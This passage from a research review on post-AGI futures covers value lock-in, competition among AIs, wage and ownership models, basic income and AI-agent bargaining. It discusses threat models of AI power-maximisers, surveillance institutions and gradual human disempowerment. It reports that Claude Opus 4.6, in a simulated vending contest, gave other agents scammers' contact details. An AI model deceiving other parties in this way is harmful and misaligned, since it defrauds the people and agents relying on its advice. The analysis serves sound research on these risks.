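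He finds this remedy frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. An authority strong enough to suppress a new value system early could become a tyranny. It could also keep out newcomers, as guilds and monopolies do, until learning and experiment stop. And it might fail anyway, because its own officials and agencies also compete with one another, and that competition could favour the forbidden values.

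Carlsmith therefore asks how bad a world of power-maximisers would be. Such beings would probably have to be very intelligent, and consciousness may come with any mind that can reflect on itself. Their world might be as varied as an ecosystem instead of endlessly repeating one design. He is uncertain about all this, and thinks the risk of a terrible outcome is high enough that people should not simply let unrestrained competition happen.

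Limits on competition would have to last, but governments so far have not lasted. Finnveden and colleagues attribute this to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. AGI could weaken all four causes. AI officials would not age, and they would not rebel if their designers had aligned them. An institution that dominated the world would have no foreign enemies, and a new invention would be unlikely to let a tiny faction overpower it.

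An institution's founders could store their values in digital minds. The institution could then consult those minds about any new case, whereas nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a modern dilemma. If it kept copies in many places, the chance of random damage corrupting most of them would fall exponentially as the number of copies grew. The minds might still change their values as they learn, so for an important decision the institution could restart several copies in their original state, brief each one differently, and let them debate and vote. An extreme version of such an institution would ban any philosophy that might change its values. It could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or a rival power, or from leaving for unoccupied parts of space.

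Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years and, unless it met aliens, more likely than not for trillions. They are more confident about storage and defence than about alignment and preventing drift, and they argue that the institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it. They call a feature of the future locked in once the range of its likely outcomes has become much smaller. Bad values could be locked in this way, but a society may also need some stability to keep bad values out. It could make its institutions resist all change except from sources it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection.

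This last suggestion comes close to a stable arrangement that preserves human agency. It requires AIs that enforce the permanent rules and accept the results of votes they could easily ignore. The voters' opinions would also have to remain their own.

Two nearer-term scenarios fall between strict control and unrestrained pluralism. Beatrice Erkers presented them in Vancouver and wrote them up with Linda Petrini for *AI Pathways*, a Foresight Institute project. In the first, people coordinate to limit autonomous AGI and get many of its benefits from powerful but controllable tools. This requires central control over autonomous AGI, but not over what people value. Anyone who secretly built the forbidden agents might gain an edge, so the agreement would need enforcement. In the second, known as d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many groups develop technology from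 the bottom up and emphasise protection. If they made defence easier than attack, they would create the condition that keeps the power-maximisers in the illustration small. The Foresight Institute offers both scenarios as starting points for criticism, not as predictions, and both stop in 2035, leaving open whether either arrangement could last.

### Competition as a source of values

Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, made the opposing case at the San Diego workshop. He contrasts "AI monotheism", in which one system improves itself until it rules everything, with "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of AIs compete. He thinks the second is more likely because most returns in the real world diminish, probably including returns to intelligence. Many people fear that world because of Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. They fear that because AIs can copy themselves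 very quickly, they may multiply until resources run short, and whatever doesn't help them reproduce will disappear.

Millidge points to plankton, which have long lived under such conditions. The ocean is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced the rest. An organism has a limited supply of energy, so becoming stronger in one respect makes it weaker in another, and each new species creates openings for others. When one species becomes common, others also gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge likens it to a coalition that forms against whoever is about to take over.

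He thinks human values came from competition as well. A group that cooperates can defeat individuals who fight each other, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Curiosity and play help animals explore, while anger and envy lead them to punish cheats and resist domination. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas such as duty, justice and liberalism, which help large numbers of strangers work together. Many animals share the underlying drives, so AIs under similar pressure might develop recognisable values too. Millidge names six conditions for this, and admits that AIs may not meet them:

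| Condition | Why it matters | What could change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one agent | One AI may become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from cooperation | Agents with varied wants have something to trade | AIs with single, opposed goals may have little to trade |
| A need to prevent cheating | Many values exist to deter deception and betrayal | AIs that can read each other's thoughts may no longer need those values |
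| Memory and reputation | Cooperation pays when agents expect to meet again | Better memories could strengthen cooperation |
| Good communication | Large groups have to negotiate | AIs may share thoughts directly, or merge and stop being separate agents |
| Limited computing power | Agents follow rules like "do not steal" because they cannot calculate every case | AIs may work out each time whether betrayal pays |

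Several of these changes would increase cooperation. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land had to worry that the general would seize the throne, and such problems have limited the size of empires. An AI could reduce this risk by sending a copy of itself. Millidge thinks AIs might combine into "super-minds", much as single cells combined into animals, and that a super-mind would have to offer values its members could share. A reader disputed this last step, arguing that a mind that wants paperclips could recruit one that wants staples by giving staples 1% of the weight in their joint goal, without making either mind's values more humane.

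Millidge offers only what he calls preliminary thoughts on how people could influence this world. He suggests that developers should align as many AIs as they can, even to different people's values, as long as those values overlap enough for most of the AIs to unite against a dangerous outlier. He also hopes that brain-computer interfaces will let people take part in the AIs' society instead of only observing it.

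Readers objected that the cooperation might not include people. One wrote that companies keep contracts and guard their reputations, but a world containing only companies would be dead. Another pointed to how humans, who cooperate with each other, have treated other animals. The first condition in the table supports this objection, because people would no longer be roughly as powerful as those around them.

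Another objection was that humans evolved to feel affection for its own sake, whereas an AI that is kind only because it has calculated that kindness is useful could easily stop once something else worked better. Millidge largely agreed. He replied that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but not reliably, and that the cooperation it produces need not involve humans. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that competition must destroy everything of value, but a weak reason to expect that people would keep any influence.

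### Rules that strangers might share

AIs from different makers could cooperate more easily if they recognised some basic rules without having to negotiate them. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch (2026) looks for such rules using Schelling points, the options people pick when they must make the same choice without communicating. For example, two people who have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow, but can no longer contact each other to set a time and place, will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch imagines asking members of all kinds of successful civilisations whether an act is "good" or "bad", with everyone trying to give the most common answer. The act is Schelling-good if that answer is "good".

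Critch concludes that stealing is Schelling-bad. Any group needs stable expectations about who controls what, and a group that endorsed theft would waste a great deal on guarding its resources. This argument is short enough that very different minds could find it and expect others to do the same, which makes them more confident in the answer. It applies at every scale, from individuals to civilisations. Critch claims that even a thief could recognise the rule, though he doesn't claim that everyone would obey it.

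A reader replied that he "kills" and "steals from" his AI coding agents all the time, by shutting them down and reclaiming their computing resources. A civilisation of AIs aligned to one central mind might treat its members this way, conquer its neighbours, and never think of theft as a moral question. Critch answered that he had asked only what civilisations would say if they tried to agree on such questions, and had not assumed that real ones do try. His answer protects the definition but makes it less useful against power-maximisers, who could give the right answer and steal anyway. The remaining agents might still use such rules to identify trustworthy partners and decide what to resist together.

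### How values can narrow without a contest

Values can also weaken without competition. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a loop in which an AI learns opinions from its users, repeats them with authority, and then learns from the users it has influenced. In the paper's mathematical model, many users and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and listens to the AI, which combines what all the users believe. The users treat the AI as an independent source, although it is partly repeating their own views, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their overconfident beliefs.

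The result depends on the number of users, how much the AI trusts each user (λ₁), and how much each user trusts the AI (λ₂), where a trust of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if users × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1, and eventually finds the truth otherwise. With 100 users, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough for the group to settle on a false answer. The model leaves out fact-checking and other ways an AI might learn independently of its users.

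Qiu and colleagues tested whether something similar could happen with opinions by having 100 copies of a small language model play people with different views, taken from an internet debating forum. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy that had read all their opinions. On all four topics, including population decline and American campaign finance, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. In one case, two opposed camps became a single cluster after 200 rounds. Language models playing people may conform more readily than people do, and the experimenters told the copies to consult the authority and update their views.

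In their third study, Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of messages from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations that 167,062 people had with a version of ChatGPT. To track the diversity of concepts in these messages, they arranged the concepts in a tree and measured how far apart two randomly chosen ones tended to be. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5.

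The evidence was more consistent when a new version of a model replaced an old one. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three replacements with data, though other measures gave mixed results for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity suggested a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and are not sure why the drops occurred. A drop in the variety of what people type into a chatbot also falls far short of a permanent loss of values.

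Having many AIs to choose from would only partly help. If each AI in the model learned from a single user, lock-in would require λ₁ × λ₂ alone to exceed 1, so the user or the AI would have to trust the other more than itself. Someone who relied that heavily on a personal AI could still become locked into a false belief, even if no AI had outcompeted its rivals.

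## States and economies that no longer need human labour

Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in Vancouver that competition sometimes forces governments to treat their own citizens badly. He has worked on this with Allan Dafoe, who leads research on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, including on *Anarchy as Architect*, an article in International Studies Quarterly (2024).

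The argument, according to Schaeffer's notes on the talk, is that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies. Over time, competition removes uncompetitive institutions, including some that are good to live under. A technology that looks harmless can therefore make people worse off if it gives an advantage to institutions that treat them badly.

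Suppose, for example, that a state survives only if its strength is within two points of the strongest kind of state that technology allows:

| Kind of state | Welfare | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal state without AI | 7 | 5 |
| Liberal state with AI | 9 | 6 |
| Autocracy with AI | 4 | 9 |

Before AI, the liberal state is safe. AI makes a better and stronger liberal state possible, but it also makes the autocracy possible, and any state with a strength below 7 now fails. Welfare falls from 7 to 4, although people could in principle have a welfare of 9.

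MacInnes and his co-authors trace such effects back to the Bronze Age. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors had them. This elite dominated the battlefield, and power became centralised. When smiths learned to work iron, rulers could arm much of the population, and massed infantry replaced the charioteers. Power spread out again, and economic inequality fell. An army of machines would be more like bronze weapons than iron ones, because its owner could win wars without arming the public. It could concentrate power even further than bronze did, because machines, unlike charioteers, don't need farmers to feed them.

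The argument depends on how strong the competition is. Japan limited its technological development for centuries, until Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steam-powered warships in 1853 and the United States forced it to open to trade. Within 15 years, the Meiji Restoration had begun to transform the country. A country can evidently keep uncompetitive institutions for a long time if no stronger power interferes.

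It also depends on whether harsh institutions really are stronger. Repression has usually been a burden on governments, because they had to pay informers and police and lost the cooperation of talented people. AI could reduce this burden. In Vancouver, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford listed four politically dangerous features of AI systems: they take in huge amounts of data, nobody can inspect their reasoning, they make decisions without human involvement, and they act too fast for democratic oversight.

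Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, disagreed with MacInnes. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how more successful strategies spread. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he argued that an equilibrium that maintains welfare exists if there are only two states. The Schwartz Reisman Institute also gives competition between just two states as an example of the conditions his result requires.

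This refutes the view that competition between states always erodes welfare. It doesn't show that two real states would reach the good equilibrium, since a game can have several equilibria. The world also has almost 200 states, although the two-state condition might roughly hold if the United States and China left all the others far behind.

Reducing the number of states to one may not help ordinary people. Levine and Modica, in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, model societies that evolve through conflict, which favours more powerful states. When outsiders have little influence, one state tends to dominate. In a simple example, this state has inefficiently high taxes, highly paid officials and low welfare for everyone else. Its most likely conquerors are fanatics who maximise power and ignore the incentives that ordinary people need. AI soldiers and officials that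 work without reward could fit this description.

### What would happen to wages

People might keep some influence over their governments if they could still earn a living. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models how wages would change in the long run. He is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He assumes that AGI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power is limited at any moment but grows without bound.

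For each kind of work, the amount done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the work people do, Q is the computing power assigned to the task, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo then distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or defending a country, is essential to growth. If the amount of it stayed fixed while the economy grew, its price would rise without limit. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or literature, can stay fixed without holding up the rest of the economy.

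Machines eventually do all bottleneck work, because the price of any work that only people did would keep rising until firms found it worth automating. People can still work alongside the machines, but their wage then depends on what the machines cost. Suppose that replacing an hour of an accountant's time takes 10 units of computing power, and that each unit could produce $3 of output elsewhere. The accountant earns $30 an hour, the value of the computing power saved. Supplementary workers who haven't been automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since firms would otherwise replace them.

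Wages therefore stop rising with output. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of computing power. If machines supply another 100 units, workers receive half of all income. If machines supply 9,900, workers receive 1%, and at 999,900 they receive 0.01%. The accountant earns the same $30 an hour in the last case as in the first, although the economy is 5,000 times larger.

The economy could take a long time to approach this limit. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On these estimates, today's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But computing capacity could eventually reach about 10⁵⁴ operations per second. Labour's share would also shrink sooner if machines need far less computation than a brain to do the same job, which they may.

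Restrepo also proves that average wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn what people earned before AGI. In a competitive economy that already uses its resources as well as possible, this move can't increase total output, so the same workers must produce, and earn, at least as much outside the zone. Individual workers can still lose a lot. Automation is gradual when computing power is scarce, which gives them time to change jobs, but a job can suddenly lose much of its value when computing power is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms.

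The proof assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, people in the AI-free zone have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that the sum of wages and income from land would rise in any case, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But a renter who owns no land would receive none of the land income, and so might not benefit from that rise.

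Even on the favourable assumptions, workers lose most of their bargaining power. A strike by half of all workers cuts output by 25% when workers produce half of it, but by only 0.5% when they produce 1%. Restrepo makes a similar point about the meaning of work, arguing that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed".

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, was gloomier about wages in his San Diego lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. He began with the Middle Ages, when land was the scarcest resource, landowners held power, and most workers produced barely enough to live on. After the Industrial Revolution, machines and technology multiplied faster than people did. This made human labour scarce and raised living standards in rich countries about twentyfold. If firms can add workers by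 building another server farm or robot, labour will no longer be scarce.

One of Korinek's simulations shows the same pattern as the wage curve in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Machines at first make the remaining human tasks more valuable, but wages collapse once machines can do about 80% of tasks. The 80% figure depends on the parameters he chose, and he presents the simulation only as a possibility. The collapse might take a while to arrive, because purely mental work makes up 10 to 20% of the economy and firms would have to build robots for the rest.

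Restrepo's result also allows for a collapse, provided that average wages don't end up lower than they were before AGI. Korinek is less confident that wages will stay above that level. He thinks they will probably fall faster than energy prices. Food takes a lot of energy to produce, so people could struggle to buy it even as most things became cheaper. Restrepo's proof doesn't hold in that situation.

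Korinek also rejects the hope that companies will always need human customers. He says an economy could be "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines", although he does not think people want such an economy. Governments would have to find new revenue, since they now rely mainly on taxes on labour. He suggests taxing consumption at first, and eventually the accumulation of AI capital.

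### What economic models take for granted

In February 2026, Jan Kulveit published a critique of economists who write about the world after AGI. He thinks most of them change a few parameters but keep the basic structure of today's economy. Their mathematics is usually correct, but their conclusions depend on assumptions that AI may break.

One assumption is that only people consume. If AIs own capital and have their own goals, their spending on those goals should probably count as consumption too. Economists also tend to treat people's preferences as fairly stable and leave other disciplines to explain them. Kulveit compares people living among much more capable AIs to a five-year-old living with her parents, who can change what she wants, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. The law protects children from some kinds of influence, and he suggests that adults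 may need similar protection from AIs. One reader thought such protection could be compatible with a free society, since liberal countries already restrict some businesses that exploit addiction.

Models also usually assume that property rights are secure. In practice, a property right is often a record in a database run by a state or company, and it has value only while the state is able and willing to enforce it. Property rights can disappear quickly, as they have under communist and colonial regimes.

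Kulveit also criticises the use of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take up time she could spend in court. If she could start up a copy of herself for a few cents, she would let the copy type, and the secretary could then charge only a few cents. The principle would still be true, but he couldn't live on his wage. If he slowed the copies down, he might not find work at any wage, just as employers today have no use for most five-year-olds.

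Restrepo's model includes this point about copies, since machines in his economy can expand into every essential task. But his equation adds human and machine work together, so a slow human colleague never delays the machines. If such delays made people unemployable, they could still fall back on the AI-free zone from his proof, but they would need land, energy and a government that let them keep both.

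Kulveit uses a calculation to illustrate how doubtful assumptions compound. If an analysis depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all of them hold is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that they are independent. If they all held or failed together, the chance would be 60%, and if some of them contradicted each other, it would be zero. The calculation also doesn't estimate how likely any actual economist's assumptions are to be right.

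Economists and other readers had mixed reactions. One economist agreed and said that publishing papers on the subject was "a nightmare", because reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and journal editors avoid risk. Another reader added that most models assume near-perfect competition, while AI may concentrate market power. This criticism applies to Restrepo's model, since wages could be lower than it predicts if a few companies controlled most computing power.

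The most substantial objection was that Kulveit had not shown that any particular conclusion was wrong. Predictions of very fast growth or a shrinking labour share don't seem to depend on whether AIs consume or influence what people want. Kulveit replied with two examples whose central assumptions he finds very unlikely: Daron Acemoglu's prediction that AI will add little to growth, and Philip Trammell's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He named Korinek as the best example of an economist who avoids these mistakes.

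The objection is right about Restrepo's main result. In his model, labour's share of income tends to zero whoever owns the computers. Kulveit's critique casts doubt on the next step, in which the rest of the income goes to human owners and governments share it out.

### Owning the machines

If nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power, people could try to be the owners. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge describes the hope that people would become rentiers, living well off the AI economy while contributing little or nothing to production. He thinks this is possible, and perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view, but he doesn't think ownership alone would keep people in control.

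English landowners lived off rents for centuries without doing much of the work, which is some encouragement for owners after AGI. But the landowners also helped to run the institutions that protected their property, since they sat in Parliament and served as local magistrates and army officers. A shareholder after AGI would depend on courts and police staffed by machines, and she could do very little if the people or AIs directing those machines decided to cancel her shares.

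She could also lose control while keeping her shares. Suppose an AI manages her portfolio and she doesn't understand the businesses it invests in. It recommends reinvesting every dividend, and its reasons are always better than her objections. She becomes extremely rich on paper, but the AI makes all the decisions. This would be relative disempowerment, and no one would have to break the law for it to happen.

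Private ownership would leave out the many people who own almost nothing when AGI arrives. Restrepo suggests that governments could treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns. One of Kulveit's readers modelled the cost of a basic income and found that AI could fund it at a much lower level of capability if the public received about a third of AI profits. A public fund would spread the income more fairly, but whoever controlled the government would also control the fund. Citizens could no longer threaten to stop working, so they would need another way to stop their rulers from taking the fund.

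David Duvenaud wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that the best plan still seems to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

### A basic income for everyone

Many people would prefer to give everyone a regular payment, whether or not they own anything. A global version would be hugely expensive at today's level of output, as Raymond Douglas concluded after the San Diego workshop. Paying 8.2 billion people $12,000 a year would cost about $98 trillion, which is about 84% of world output in 2025 (roughly $117 trillion at market exchange rates). That would leave little for investment, hospitals, schools or armies.

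One objection is that AI will make the world much richer. If output grew by 20% a year, it would be ten times larger after about 13 years, and the same payment would cost little more than 8% of output. At 50% a year, this would take less than six years. Korinek mentions both growth rates but says he has no idea which is more plausible. He suggests estimating the limit on growth by asking how long robots and server farms would take to double their number.

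Growth on this scale would solve the problem of cost, but it might come after people needed the money. A call centre worker in Manila could lose her job years before the world economy had grown tenfold. And $12,000 might not buy enough if AI companies had bid up the price of land and energy.

Rich countries might not pay for a global basic income even if it cost them little. In 2024 they gave about a third of 1% of their national income as official aid, although most could easily have given more. A global basic income would require the countries that own most of the AI to send money every year to billions of people who have nothing those countries need. A treaty could oblige them to pay, but poor countries would have no means of enforcing it against much stronger ones.

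Within a rich country, voters could at least demand the payment while the economy still needs them. They might write it into the constitution and give every citizen the right to sue for it. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could ignore a court ruling as easily as an election result. Korinek adds that hardly anyone outside the political fringes takes basic income seriously, or alternatives such as job guarantees and personal allotments of computing power. People may therefore lose much of their leverage before they try to use it.

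### Bargaining through AI agents

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind has a more decentralised proposal, which he calls "Coasian bargaining at scale". It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can settle many conflicts by private agreement if their rights are clear and bargaining takes little time and money. Bargaining is usually too slow and expensive, so governments make general rules instead. AI agents could negotiate for everyone quickly and at very little cost.

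Suppose a data centre's fans keep 1,000 households awake. Quieter fans would cost $30,000 a month, and the households would pay $50 each, or $50,000 in total, for a month of good sleep. Everyone could gain from a deal, but nobody has the time to organise 1,000 households. Their AI agents could do it in seconds. The households would pay for the fans if the data centre has a right to make noise, and the data centre would pay if the households have a right to quiet.

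This would give people a say in many decisions that no election could cover, but their say would depend on their money. If the same households lost their wages and could afford only $20 each, they would together offer $20,000 and the noise would continue. The legal right to quiet would then matter much more to them, and bargaining can't decide who starts with that right.

For bargaining to be cheap, people also need agents they can trust. One of Kulveit's readers expects AI to make deals more expensive because it makes fraud much easier. In a simulated contest between AI-run vending businesses, other agents asked Claude Opus 4.6 for good suppliers, and it gave them the contact details of scammers. A household could have to negotiate against the data centre's far more capable agent, or use an agent whose maker has a stake in the result.

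Someone would therefore have to punish fraud, set standards for agents and enforce the data centre's commitments. Krier's proposal depends on a state that does this even for people who contribute nothing to its economy. Voters might keep such a state responsive by building the stronger democratic institutions that Aviv Ovadya wants, but they would have to do so before the state stopped needing their taxes and labour.
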